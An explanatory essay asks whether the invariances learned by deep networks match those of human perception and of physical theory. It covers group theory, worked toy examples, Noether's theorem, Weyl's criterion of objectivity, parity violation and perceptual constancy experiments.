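# Whether the invariances that deep networks learn are those of human perception and scientific theory

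## Invariance, symmetry and what "the same structure" could mean

A system is invariant to a change when its response stays the same. Human vision is invariant to many changes of viewpoint, and the laws of physics are the same in every place and direction. Artificial neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, also learn to give the same answer for many versions of an input. Researchers in all three fields use the word "invariance" and often the same mathematics. Whether they are describing the same structure is disputed and depends on what counts as the same.

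A person who sees a chair turned upside down still calls it a chair. An image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list, may or may not answer "chair". In mechanics, the chair is a rigid body. Turning it over preserves its mass and the distances between its points, and its equations of motion keep their form as long as everything that acts on it, including the Earth's pull, turns too. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) uses this chair to carry the idea of symmetry over from physics to machine learning. But the word a person says, the category a classifier scores highest and the distances between the chair's points are different things, and none of them follows from another.

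### Transformations, groups and responses

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes in layers. The first layer turns the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into a new list of numbers, called activations. Each later layer turns the previous layer's activations into new ones, and the last layer produces the output, which for a classifier is one score per category. Training means running the network on examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to those answers.

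A transformation is a rule that turns every possible input into another, such as "rotate the picture by 90°". A set of transformations is a group if applying any two in succession has the same effect as applying one in the set, if the set includes doing nothing, and if it includes a transformation that undoes each one. In *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022) give the example of a square picture of a teapot, which has eight transformations made up of quarter turns with or without a mirror reflection. The orbit of an input is every result of applying the group's transformations to it, which for the teapot is eight pictures. The orbit of a blank square contains only one picture, because all eight transformations leave it unchanged.

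The solid chair is a harder case than the flat picture. Turning the chair over reveals the underside of the seat, which the old picture does not show, so no rule applied to the pixels alone could produce the new picture. The group of rotations acts on the chair itself. Perin and Deny's definition covers both cases.

Some harmless changes do not form a group. Stretching a photograph very slightly preserves its content, but many slight stretches add up to a large one, which may not. For such cases, *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) replaces exact invariance with a graded condition, under which the response may change only in proportion to how far the deformation departs from a true symmetry. Many of the changes people disregard in everyday vision are of this kind. For example, when several objects in a video move differently, the scene keeps its meaning, though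 no single shift of the frame describes their motion.

Now write x for an input, g for a transformation, gx for the transformed input and f for the response. The response is invariant under a group if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every input and every g in the group. It is equivariant if

f(gx) = g'f(x),

where g' is the change in the response that corresponds to g. A program that draws a box around each dog in a photograph should be equivariant: turn the photograph and the box should turn with it. If g' is "do nothing", the second formula becomes the first, so invariance is a special case of equivariance, as Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, point out.

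A symmetry, by contrast, belongs to the thing that a system responds to. It is a transformation that leaves a stated property of an object, a dataset or a law unchanged, so whether a transformation is a symmetry depends on the property. Bronstein and colleagues note that a mirror flip is a symmetry for someone examining tissue slides, which can go under the microscope either way up, but not for someone reading road signs. Perin and Deny define the symmetries of a dataset as the group transformations that leave an object's category unchanged. People usually decide the categories in photograph collections, so the symmetries of these datasets depend partly on human judgement, whereas the symmetries of physical laws do not depend on labels.

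The last definition, that of an equivalence class, doesn't require a group. An equivalence class is the set of all inputs to which a system gives the same response. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define such sets, which they call pre-images, at several depths of a network. The inputs in a set may share the same activations in some layer, the same final scores, or only the same winning category. The sets get larger towards the output because two pictures with identical activations in a layer must also get identical scores, but two pictures can both be classified as "chair" with quite different scores.

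An invariance therefore belongs to a particular response, not to a whole system. A person who names the upside-down chair, which is an invariant response, can also say that it is upside down, which is an equivariant one. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked language models that accept pictures to choose the angle of a rotated photograph from 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Three human evaluators averaged over 97% on a subset of 50 photographs, probably helped by a screening step that removed photographs most of them got wrong. The models nearly always recognised upright photographs as upright, but none, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reliably tell 90° from 270°. A model that fails this test could still name every object in every position.

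Invariance is also easy to achieve. A program that answers "chair" to every picture is invariant to every transformation, so an invariance is informative only when we also know which differences the system still registers. Similarly, Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can score as more invariant than networks that acquired an invariance through training or by design, and that apparent invariance on pictures far from the training data may be plain insensitivity.

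### A strip of four numbers

A small example shows exactly how symmetries differ from equivalence classes. The objects are strips of four digits, and the transformations are cyclic shifts, which move every digit the same number of places to the right and return any that drop off the end to the front. There are four shifts, counting "no shift", and they form a group. The orbit of (3,1,0,0) consists of (3,1,0,0), (0,3,1,0), (0,0,3,1) and (1,0,0,3).

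Two simple responses to a strip are the sum of its digits and its largest digit.

| Strip | Sum | Largest digit |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1,0,0) | 4 | 3 |
| (0,3,1,0) | 4 | 3 |
| (2,2,0,0) | 4 | 2 |
| (3,3,0,0) | 6 | 3 |

Both responses are invariant under shifts, as the first two rows illustrate. Yet the sum puts (2,2,0,0) in one class with (3,1,0,0), and the largest digit separates them. With (3,3,0,0) it is the other way round. Two systems can share a symmetry and still have different equivalence classes, and learning that both are shift-invariant tells one nothing about which strips outside the orbit they will confuse. (The position of the largest digit, where there is only one, is an equivariant response: shift the strip by one place and the position goes up by one, wrapping round at the end.)

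A third response codes a strip as the largest of the four-digit numbers formed by its four shifts. The code for (0,3,1,0) is 3100, and the code for (3,0,1,0) is 3010. The equivalence classes of this code are exactly the orbits, the smallest that any shift-invariant response can have. Any two strips with the same code also have the same sum, but strips with the same sum often have different codes. The sum therefore has every invariance of the code but also many others, so how much invariance the two share depends on which one is taken as the reference. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) proposes a directional measure of shared invariance for networks, and reports that existing measures of similarity between representations can miss what it detects.

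The strips also show why networks need more than weighted sums. A linear response multiplies each digit by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To be invariant under shifts, it must give all four places the same weight, so it is just a multiple of the sum. Bronstein and colleagues note that, for pictures, a linear response that is invariant to shifts could use only the average colour. Taking the largest value avoids this limit because it is not linear.

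### Two ways of differing from people

A network and a person classifying the same pictures can disagree in two ways. The network may react to a change that people ignore, or it may ignore a change that people notice. Jacobsen and colleagues describe networks as both too sensitive to changes that do not matter for the task and too invariant to changes that do. Oversensitivity is the better-known fault, and it shows up when an alteration too small for people to care about changes the network's answer.

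Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the opposite fault, excessive invariance. Changing 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 can make people read it as a 5, while an excessively invariant network still classifies it as a 3. They also argue that reducing one fault can worsen the other. The usual defence against oversensitivity requires the network to give the same answer for every picture within a fixed pixel distance of a training picture. But pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see. Some digits are much closer to a different digit than to other versions of themselves. A small fixed distance therefore leaves the network oversensitive to those other versions, while a large one makes it give the different digit the same label.

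Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 (where 1 is the difference between black and white) could not change its correct answer. On digits altered within that limit, the network's label matched the human label in 60% of cases when a program had made the alterations, and in 12% when the researchers had made them by hand, which is about chance for ten digits. The guarantee was valid, but it covered images that people no longer saw as the same digit. Choosing a better distance measure is not an easy fix, because they prove that constructing one that matches human labels is as hard as the classification task. The experiment used only handwritten digits because no other image dataset at the time had networks robust enough to show the effect, so the size of the effect on photographs was a prediction.

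Testing for oversensitivity and testing for excessive invariance require different experiments. Rotating chairs and counting the network's wrong answers can reveal only oversensitivity, because the test starts from a change that people ignore. To find excessive invariance, researchers have to start from inputs that the network treats as equivalent and show them to people.

### Four senses of sameness

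"The network has the same invariances as people" can mean that the two have the same equivalence classes, that the same group of transformations leaves their responses unchanged, that they extend an invariance to new items in the same way, or that they represent the transformation internally in the same way. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Two systems have the same equivalence classes when each confuses exactly the pairs of inputs that the other confuses. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) test for this in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* They generate inputs that a network represents almost identically, which other researchers call model metamers, and ask whether people also see them as alike. They found that the answer depended heavily on how one searches for the inputs. Equal accuracy does not show that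 two systems have the same equivalence classes. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw rotated objects for only 40 milliseconds scored about as low as vision networks but made mistakes on different pictures.

If two systems sort every possible input into the same classes, the same transformations leave both systems' responses unchanged, because a transformation does this exactly when it never moves an input out of its class. But experiments cover only a sample of inputs, and two systems can have the same classes on a sample and still have different invariances. For example, the sum of all four digits in a strip equals the sum of the first three whenever the strip ends in 0, so the two sums have the same classes on those strips. Shifting (3,1,0,0) two places to (0,0,3,1) leaves the full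 sum at 4 but reduces the sum of the first three digits to 3. Only the full sum is shift-invariant, and a test set of strips that end in 0 would not reveal this difference.

Saying that two systems share a group of transformations is a weaker claim about any particular pair of inputs, as the sum and the largest digit showed, but it can be made about systems that take different inputs. Mechanics does not sort photographs into categories, so we cannot compare a person with a law of motion by their equivalence classes of photographs. But the group of rotations can act both on the positions of a body's parts and on whatever a brain or a network computes from a view of that body. Comparisons between perception and physics therefore usually have to start with groups of transformations.

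Two systems can agree on the group for the items they have learned but differ on new ones. Suppose that two programs have learned to call every shift of (3,1,0,0) "A" and every shift of (2,2,0,0) "B". The first stores all eight strips in a list with their names. The second computes the highest-number code described above and stores only two codes. Shifting any of those eight strips changes neither program's answer. Both programs then learn that (5,0,0,0) is "C" and are given (0,0,5,0). The first has no entry for it, while the second answers "C". The second program shows transfer, which is the application of an invariance to items never seen transformed in training. Perin and Deny give the everyday example of a child who handles toys in every position but sees heavy furniture in only a few. They ask whether a network trained on a similar mix of examples would recognise the furniture from an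 unusual side. In their experiments with rotated digits, conventional networks mostly failed at this kind of transfer unless the training angles were closely spaced.

Two systems can agree perfectly on new items and still work differently inside. Suppose one program sorts the digits of a strip from largest to smallest and outputs the first, while another doubles every digit in place, takes the largest and halves it. Both output the largest digit of every possible strip, so they have the same classes, the same symmetries and the same transfer. After the first step, however, the sorting program no longer has the original order, while the doubling program still has the whole strip, which shifts whenever the input does. One could use the doubled digits, but not the sorted list, to work out how far (3,1,0,0) had been shifted.

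Higgins and colleagues describe the same choice for networks and for the brain. A system can discard position and orientation on the way to a category, or it can keep them in an equivariant form and drop them only at the output. They favour the second because a general intelligence cannot know in advance which information a later task will need. The person who names the chair and reports that it is upside down must have kept the orientation somewhere. The models that gave wrong angles in RotBench may still have kept it too, because a layer can hold information that never reaches the answer.

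Inspecting the parts one at a time does not settle the question either. Kvinge and colleagues prove that a composite function can be invariant when neither of its two parts is. Suppose the first step doubles only the leading digit of a strip, and the second halves the leading digit and then returns the largest digit. Neither step is invariant under shifts, but their composition is, because it returns the largest digit of the original strip.

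## Symmetry in scientific theories, from Klein to Weyl and after

Anyone comparing perception with physics through groups of transformations must first choose a group. Nineteenth-century geometry had the same problem, because it had split into several theories in which different properties of a figure mattered. Felix Klein proposed a solution in 1872, in a programme he wrote on joining the philosophical faculty at Erlangen, reissued in English as *A Comparative Review of Recent Researches in Geometry* (Klein, 2008). He defined a geometry by a space and a group of transformations of that space. The geometry studies the properties that these transformations leave unchanged.

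In modern terms, the best-known geometries form a sequence, which the table illustrates with a square drawn on a sheet of paper. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it and adds more.

| Geometry | Changes it adds | What the square can become | A property that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Sliding, turning and flipping the sheet | The same square elsewhere | Length |
| Affine | Stretching the whole sheet in one direction, or slanting it | A parallelogram | Parallel sides |
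| Projective | Viewing the sheet from an angle, as in a photograph | A four-sided figure with converging sides | Straight sides |
| Topological | Bending and stretching without tearing or gluing | A wavy outline | Being one closed loop |

The last step is exact only if one adds points at infinity to the plane, because a projective transformation can send ordinary points there. Klein's own starting group, which he called the principal group, also included enlarging and shrinking, so it preserved angles and the ratios between lengths but not the lengths themselves. He concluded more generally that a larger group leaves fewer properties unchanged.

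A property lost in this way can be recovered as a relation to another figure. If we can turn the sheet freely, "the top edge" no longer picks out a particular side of the square. But if we draw an arrow next to the square and turn the two together, "the edge the arrow points to" is the same side after every turn. Klein proved in general that studying figures together with an extra figure under the full group is the same as studying them alone under only the transformations that keep the extra figure in place.

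Klein considered the choice of group for abstract spaces arbitrary and all choices equally valuable. His programme therefore specifies which properties each group leaves unchanged, but not which group to use for the physical world or for perception, the case that the philosopher Ernst Cassirer later asked about.

### Objects, laws and descriptions

In physics, an object, a law and a description can each have symmetries. A plain ball is a symmetric object because it looks the same after any rotation. A law is symmetric under a transformation if the transformation turns every motion the law allows into another allowed motion. Newton's law of gravity has no preferred direction, yet each planet moves in an ellipse that points in a particular direction. Rotating the ellipse gives a different orbit that the law also allows. Weyl (1952), in *Symmetry*, remarked that if nature were nothing but law,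 every phenomenon would share the full symmetry of the laws. Since phenomena do not all share it, some features of the world must be accidental.

The symmetries of a description come from choices about how to describe an event, such as where to put the axes or which units to use. Physicists call a transformation active if it changes the event and passive if it changes only the description.

Suppose a ball of mass 1 moves along a straight line at velocity 3 and hits a second ball of mass 1, which is at rest. The collision is elastic, meaning the total kinetic energy (half the mass times the velocity squared, summed over both balls) is the same before and after. In a head-on elastic collision, balls of equal mass exchange velocities. For someone walking alongside in the same direction at velocity 1, each ball's velocity is lower by 1.

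| Frame | Velocities before | Velocities after | Total momentum | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Walker | 2 and −1 | −1 and 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

The balls exchange velocities in both frames, and in each frame the energy is the same before and after the collision. But the amount of energy differs between the two frames. Conservation means that a quantity stays the same over time within one frame, but the quantity can still differ from one frame to another.

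The exchange rule is equivariant, not invariant. Exchanging the velocities and then subtracting 1 gives the same result as subtracting 1 and then exchanging them. The difference between the two velocities is invariant, since it has size 3 in both frames. The total energy is neither. If the first ball had moved at −3 towards a ball at rest on its other side, the energy in the table's frame would still have been 4.5, but the walker would have calculated 8.5. To convert an energy from one frame to another, one also needs the total momentum P (the sum of mass times velocity):

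E' = E − wP + w²,

where w is the walker's velocity and the two masses are 1. It follows that energy can be conserved in both frames only if momentum is conserved too.

The walker's transformation is passive because it redescribes a single collision. Rolling the balls along the table at 2 and −1 would be an active transformation, producing a second collision with the same numbers. Anyone can redescribe the first collision, but it is a fact about mechanics that the exchange rule still works afterward. A walker who was speeding up could still describe the collision, but in the walker's frame, balls that nobody had pushed would appear to accelerate, and the laws of motion would need extra terms.

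Machine learning also has passive symmetries, which Soledad Villar and others have studied under that name. For example, a chemist usually has to list a molecule's atoms in some order to give the molecule to a neural network. A prediction of the molecule's energy that depended on this order would be wrong under any theory of chemistry.

### Noether's theorem and Wigner's three levels

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether published a theorem that explains why quantities such as energy and momentum are conserved. As *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* puts it in words, every symmetry of a system's Lagrangian under a continuous transformation corresponds to a conservation law. The Lagrangian is a formula from which physicists derive the equations of motion, and for simple mechanical systems it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. A continuous transformation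 is one that can be made as small as one likes, such as a shift or a rotation but not a mirror reflection. The standard pairs are:

- shifts in time and the conservation of energy
- shifts in space and the conservation of momentum
- rotations and the conservation of angular momentum

*Conservation of Energy* traces the theorem to results that Lagrange, Hamilton and Jacobi found in the nineteenth century, which Max Born and then Noether generalised.

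The two balls show how the second pair works. While they touch, they push on each other like the ends of a small spring, and the potential energy depends only on the distance between them. Shifting both balls by the same amount therefore leaves the potential energy unchanged. This requires the two pushes to be equal and opposite, because otherwise moving the pair would take or release energy. So whatever momentum one ball gains, the other loses. If a second spring tied one ball to a fixed post, shifting the balls but not the post would change the potential energy, and the balls' total momentum would no longer be constant.

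Physicists were slow to treat symmetries as important in their own right. In *Symmetry and conservation laws*, Wigner (1964) pointed out that Newton's equations were already invariant under rotations and displacements, but that there had seemed little point in emphasising this. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1963 for applying symmetry principles to atomic nuclei and elementary particles, and the title of his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (Wigner, 1963), lists three levels of physical knowledge. In the collision, the velocities 3 and 0 belong to the events, the exchange rule is a law, and the statement that the rule holds in every steadily moving frame is an invariance principle.

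Laws connect events, and invariance principles connect laws or limit which laws are possible. Wigner remarked, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, that someone who knew every event at every place and time would have no use for laws. By the same reasoning, someone who knew all the laws would learn nothing from invariance principles. They are useful to people who know only some of the laws. Suppose a physicist has seen only the collision in the table's frame and guesses that the faster ball always stops and passes its velocity to the other. The guess fits the data, but for the walker it predicts final velocities of 0 and 2, when the actual ones are −1 and 2. If the invariance principle is true, the physicist can reject the guess without a second experiment.

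The levels also separate achievements that are easily confused in a neural network. For example, a network trained on planetary orbits may predict positions accurately without computing the forces given by the law of gravity.

It is disputed whether invariance principles stand above laws. According to *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, Wigner regarded them as a precondition for discovering laws at all. If the outcome of an experiment depended on where and when someone did it, nobody could find a regularity by repeating it. *Are All Laws of Nature Created Equal?* raises a mathematical doubt. In the usual formalism, a symmetry is a transformation T that gives the same result whether one applies it before or after the system evolves, which is the same condition that the exchange rule met. But the evolution and T both act on the states of the system, so on this formulation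 the symmetry seems to be on the same level as the law rather than above it.

### Weyl on objectivity

Klein had let mathematicians choose their group of transformations, but Hermann Weyl, a mathematician who also worked on relativity and quantum theory, wanted to find the group that belongs to the physical world. He called a transformation that preserves something's structure an "automorphism". In *Symmetry*, he concluded that "objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms".

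Weyl's example is the word "vertical". Epicurus thought that a line could be vertical in itself. Weyl treated "this line is vertical" as short for "this line has the direction of gravity at this place". That direction differs from place to place on the Earth, and moving matter would change it. The short statement is not objective, because rotating the line alone can make it false. The full statement remains true if we rotate everything together, because it relates the line to gravity. This is Klein's point about the square and the arrow, applied to physics.

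The value of the criterion depends on the group chosen. Weyl called two systems of reference equally admissible if all the laws of nature have the same algebraic form in both, and he defined the physical automorphisms as the transformations between such systems. The laws therefore determine the group, which may differ from the group of geometry. In geometry, a building and its scale model are similar figures. Physics does not allow such a change of scale, because the laws of atoms fix an absolute length, so a house twice the size cannot be built from atoms twice the size.

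Special relativity changed the group again, and with it what counts as objective. Before Einstein, most people thought that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. In special relativity, the Lorentz group relates the frames of steadily moving observers. These observers can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous, but they agree about which events a light signal could connect. On Weyl's criterion, the causal structure of the world is therefore objective, but simultaneity at a distance is not.

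### From "it varies" to "it is not real"

Weyl's claim was mainly about knowledge. *Weyl's search for a difference between 'physical' and 'mathematical' automorphisms* (2015) notes that his arguments served an epistemological purpose, even though he spoke of the automorphisms "of the physical world", which sounds like a claim about what exists. Later philosophers have used symmetries to draw conclusions about what exists. López (2023), in *Should physical symmetries guide metaphysics?*, lays out the inference. First, the laws are symmetric under some transformation. Second, a quantity that varies under this transformation is superfluous, not objective, undetectable or unmeasurable. Third, we should not include such quantities in our account of fundamental reality. The conclusion is that the quantity is not fundamental.

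The inference is strongest for absolute velocity, meaning velocity relative to space itself. In a copy of a laboratory where everything, including the instruments, moves faster by the same amount in the same direction, Newtonian mechanics predicts that balls collide just as they do in the original. Speedometers also show the same readings, because they obey the same laws as the balls. No experiment could tell the two laboratories apart, so the theory's predictions don't depend on absolute velocity.

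Philosophers differ over the second step. According to López, Robert Nozick, like Weyl, connects symmetry with objectivity, while Shamik Dasgupta connects it with what we can detect, and Jenann Ismael and Bas van Fraassen with what we can measure. Ismael, van Fraassen and Dasgupta also recognise that the inference needs a separate principle favouring theories with less structure. Without that principle, one could accept that absolute velocity is undetectable and still believe that it exists.

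The main weakness is the inference from "varies" to "not real". López argues that a quantity can depend on the frame of reference and still be real, and that the inference can at best show which quantities are fundamental. The example of the colliding balls supports this. Their energy is 4.5 in the table's frame and 2.5 in the walker's, but "their energy relative to the table is 4.5" is true for everyone, including the walker, who can measure the table's motion and calculate it. The varying amounts also have an invariant consequence. If the balls were made of clay and stuck together, they would move off at 1.5 in the table's frame and 0.5 in the walker's, and their kinetic energy would fall from 4.5 to 2.25 in the table's frame and from 2.5 to 0.25 in the walker's. The loss is 2.25 in both frames, so both observers agree about how much the clay heats up. The inference therefore gives a reason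 to doubt that the balls alone have a single true amount of kinetic energy, but no reason to doubt that kinetic energy is real.

It is also hard to say which transformations count as symmetries. If every rule that turns allowed motions into allowed motions were a symmetry, one could always invent a rule that turns a given motion into a completely different one, and almost every difference between them would become "superfluous". López cites Gordon Belot's warning that an inference from such a loose definition would be a recipe for disaster. Restricting the definition to transformations between situations that are physically the same would require already knowing which differences are real. Belot and David Wallace doubt that any definition will work.

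López's own objections concern the first step. A law in its general form can have a symmetry that its applications lack. The law of gravity has no preferred direction, but the equation for a ball falling in a room does, because it holds the Earth's position fixed. Concluding from the general law that space has no preferred direction requires assuming that the general law is a better guide to reality than its applications. Many physicists and philosophers would grant this assumption, but it is metaphysical and does not follow from the mathematics. López also distinguishes symmetries that physicists discover from those they require of any acceptable theory. If physicists accept only theories with a certain symmetry, the symmetry of the accepted theory is weak evidence about the world.

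### The symmetry of left and right

Physicists can check whether nature has a symmetry they have assumed. Weyl tells how Ernst Mach, as a boy, was shocked to learn that an electric current in a wire turns a compass needle hung parallel to the wire in one particular direction. The wire and needle look the same on both sides of the plane through them, so nothing should have made the needle turn one way rather than the other. But reflection in that plane swaps the needle's north and south poles while leaving the current's direction alone, so the arrangement was never symmetric. Physicists kept the mirror symmetry of the laws and corrected their account of how magnetism changes under reflection.

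In 1952 Weyl wrote that no law of nature distinguished left from right, and he included reflections among the physical automorphisms. Four years later, Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang examined the evidence for this mirror symmetry, which physicists call parity conservation. They did so because two particles seemed identical in mass and lifetime but decayed in ways that a single particle could not if parity was conserved. They found good support for parity conservation in electromagnetism and in the strong force that binds nuclei, but no experiment had tested it for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay.

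Chien-Shiung Wu and her collaborators did the experiment with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal whose nuclei spin and give off electrons as they decay. They cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins. If a mirror lies flat beneath an upright spinning top, the reflected top turns in the same direction, but its up and down are swapped. So if the law of decay were the same in the mirror, equal numbers of electrons would leave in both directions along the spin axis. Wu's team found that more electrons came out opposite to the direction of the spin, and when they reversed the field, the preferred direction also reversed.

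This time physicists could not save the symmetry by correcting how the quantities transform. After the results appeared in 1957, they gave up mirror symmetry for the weak force and kept it for the others. Weyl's criterion did not need to change, but reflections alone no longer counted as physical automorphisms. Many physicists then expected the laws to be symmetric under a reflection combined with swapping particles and antiparticles. In 1964 an experiment on the decay of particles called kaons showed that the weak force violates this symmetry too.

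## Which changes human perception ignores

Physicists learned from an experiment that some laws of nature change under mirror reflection. Psychologists can test perception in a similar way, by transforming what a person sees and recording whether the response changes. Several thinkers expected the transformations that people ignore to be those of geometry. The idea began with Hermann von Helmholtz, a physicist and physiologist. The philosopher Ernst Cassirer stated it in terms of mathematical groups, and the psychologist James Gibson looked for invariants in the light that reaches the eye.

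### Helmholtz, Cassirer and Gibson

Helmholtz held that sensations are signs of things, not pictures, so a sensation need not resemble its cause, just as the word "red" does not look red. Stemeroff's *The Notorious Man-in-the-Street* explains that Helmholtz required only that like objects in like circumstances produce like signs. Perception can then get the lawful order of things right without copying them. People learn this order largely by moving. In 1878 Helmholtz described each movement that alters how objects look as an experiment on whether we have understood "the invariant relations of the phenomena". Cutting's *Four Assumptions About Invariance in Perception* (1983) quotes the passage but warns that the word "invariant" is partly the translator's; another English version has "lawlike behavior".

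Helmholtz came closest to describing a group in his work on geometry. According to Biagioli (2018), in *Articulating Space in Terms of Transformation Groups*, he took it as an observed fact that we can move solid bodies and lay them on one another without changing their shape or size, and he argued that measurement would be impossible otherwise. Klein and the mathematician Sophus Lie later described these movements as a group. Helmholtz did not think people were born with Euclid's version of them. He imagined the world in a convex mirror, where bodies shrink as they approach the edge. The inhabitants' rulers shrink too, so every measurement they make corresponds to one of ours. Helmholtz expected that a newcomer used to flat space would misjudge distances at first but learn to see them correctly. Evidence that people cannot recalibrate their vision like this, or that they perceive space fully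 before any experience of it, would count against his view.

Cassirer (1944), in *The concept of group and the theory of perception*, held that we could not perceive objects without the concepts of group and invariant. A plate produces different ellipses when seen from different angles. On Cassirer's account, seeing one plate means treating these ellipses as variations under a single rule, which is a group of transformations. In his view, experience prompts the mind to use a particular group but does not supply the concept of a group.

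No single experiment could refute this, and Cutting calls the claim only partly empirical. But Cassirer also conceded that perception, unlike geometry, is a matter of "more or less", and that beyond certain limits it follows no further transformations. This concession can be tested. If those limits turned out to be narrow, or different for every task, the group would explain little about perception.

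Gibson placed the invariants outside the mind. *The Psychology of Representation*, an unpublished manuscript, sets out his notion of the ambient optic array, which is the structure of the light arriving at a point in the air from all around. The array changes as an observer walks about, but some relations in it stay the same. One of Gibson's examples was the cross ratio. For four points A, B, C and D along a line, it is

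(AC × BD) / (BC × AD).

Four fence posts a metre apart have a cross ratio of (2 × 2) / (1 × 3), or 4/3. In a photograph taken from near one end of the fence, the gaps might measure 6, 2 and 1 centimetres. The distances and their simple ratios have changed, but the cross ratio is (8 × 3) / (2 × 9), which is again 4/3.

Gibson claimed that such invariants exist in the light, that they correspond to permanent properties of the environment, and that people perceive by means of them and not by interpreting sensations. In the psychologist Mace's summary, perception then needs no intervening images, memories or other mental structures. Geometry guarantees that the cross ratio exists, but not that people use it. An invariant that people cannot detect would count against Gibson's third claim.

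Cutting describes two invariants that people may make little use of. Objects scattered over the ground look denser with distance, but people are not very sensitive to this gradient as a sign of depth. When someone moves straight towards a surface, everything in view streams outward from the point they are heading for, but observers in the experiments Cutting reviewed could locate that point only to within about 10°, or almost 2 metres on a wall 10 metres away. Later experiments by William Warren and colleagues, which used moving dots to simulate walking, found errors nearer 1°, so people can use this second invariant in some conditions but not in others.

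Gibson also argued that when a property of the array varies lawfully with the observer's position, the law itself defines an invariant. Cutting agrees with the vision scientist Shimon Ullman that this use of the word is too broad to be helpful. In the terms used here, a lawful variation is an equivariance, and if it counted as an invariance, every regular response would pass the test.

Thresholds cause a deeper problem for the analogy with groups. Changes too small to notice, like slight stretches of a photograph, can add up to an obvious one, so they do not form a group. Nor does "looks the same as" sort things into equivalence classes. A person might see no difference between lines of 100 and 100.5 millimetres, or between 100.5 and 101, but still see the difference between 100 and 101. The 100.5 millimetre line would then have to be in the same class as each of the other two, even though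 those two cannot be in the same class.

### Constancies

These difficulties would matter little if people reliably ignored large, ordinary changes. The best-known examples of people ignoring such changes are the perceptual constancies. When a friend walks from 5 metres away to 10, the friend's image in the eye halves in height, but the friend does not seem to shrink. For small angles, an object's size is proportional to the angle it fills multiplied by its distance. Size constancy therefore requires a response that stays the same when the angle halves and the apparent distance doubles. This differs from invariance to image size, since an image of a given size could come from a nearby doll or a distant adult.

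Alfred Holway and Edwin Boring tested size constancy in 1941. They showed observers discs at distances from 10 to 120 feet, each just large enough to fill the same visual angle, and asked them to adjust a nearby disc until it looked equally big. With both eyes open in an ordinary corridor, observers came close to the true size. When they looked with one eye through a small hole and the experimenters hid the corridor's surfaces, their settings moved towards the size that would match the visual angle. The discs and distances had not changed, so the constancy depended on information about distance.

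Lightness constancy is similar. The light a surface sends to the eye is the product of the illumination and the fraction the surface reflects. If sunshine is 30 times as strong as the light in shade, white paper that reflects 90% in shade sends less light to the eye than black paper that reflects 4% in the sun (90 units against 120), but the white paper still looks white. One explanation is that people respond to the ratio of light from neighbouring surfaces, which stays the same when the illumination on both changes by the same factor. In Hans Wallach's 1948 experiments, observers matched two grey discs on differently lit rings by making the ratio of disc to ring about equal. But a black disc lit alone by a hidden spotlight looks white until someone puts white paper next to it in the same beam.

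Colour constancy also weakens when a scene has fewer cues about the lighting. David Brainard and colleagues found that people corrected for most of a change in the colour of the lighting when they viewed a rich scene, but for very little of it when the experimenters had removed the cues from surrounding surfaces. People can also see different colours in the same picture. In 2015 millions disagreed over whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold, probably because they made different assumptions about the lighting.

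Perceptual constancies are invariances to a change in one quantity when the scene shows a matching change in another. A mathematical group can describe the ideal case, but it does not predict when constancy will fail, because that depends on the available cues.

### New letters at new sizes and places

Familiar objects are a poor test of whether people can ignore changes in size or position, because people have already seen them at many sizes and in many places. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* cites a finding by Irving Biederman and Eric Cooper that people recognised a line drawing they had seen before just as quickly at a new size as at the old one. This could reflect either a general ability to ignore changes in size or memories of many examples at different sizes.

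Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, separated the two by testing people on Korean letters they had never learned. Participants looked at a dot for one second, saw a letter for 33 milliseconds, which was too short for an eye movement, and then saw a second letter for the same time and judged whether it was the same one. The second letter could differ in size or position. On some trials it was a similar-looking distractor, so answering "same" every time would score 50%.

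Changing the size of the letters made little difference to accuracy, and the effect was not statistically significant. With both letters at the centre of view, ten participants averaged over 85% correct when one letter was 0.5° tall and the other 2°, in either order, and over 83% when one was ten times the size of the other. Three Korean readers, tested for comparison, scored above 92%.

Position mattered much more. After seeing a letter 2° tall at the centre, participants still recognised it well 7° to the side. For letters half a degree tall, accuracy fell markedly after a shift of only 1°. Participants could recognise larger letters after longer shifts, so the region of good performance was roughly V-shaped when plotted by size and distance from the centre. They did worse when they had first seen the letter off-centre. Vision gets coarser away from the centre of gaze, which partly explains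 the drop in accuracy, but blur cannot be the whole explanation, since the Korean readers scored above 85% at the farthest positions tested with the newcomers. Familiarity with the letters widened the range, although three readers are too few to show by how much.

Han and colleagues report that earlier experiments had reached conclusions ranging from complete position invariance for animal-like shapes to invariance only in special conditions. A limited range of tolerated shifts would explain much of this disagreement. It also means that the shifts people tolerate, like changes too small to notice, do not form a group. People rarely notice this limit because they can move their eyes to bring the object back to the centre of their vision.

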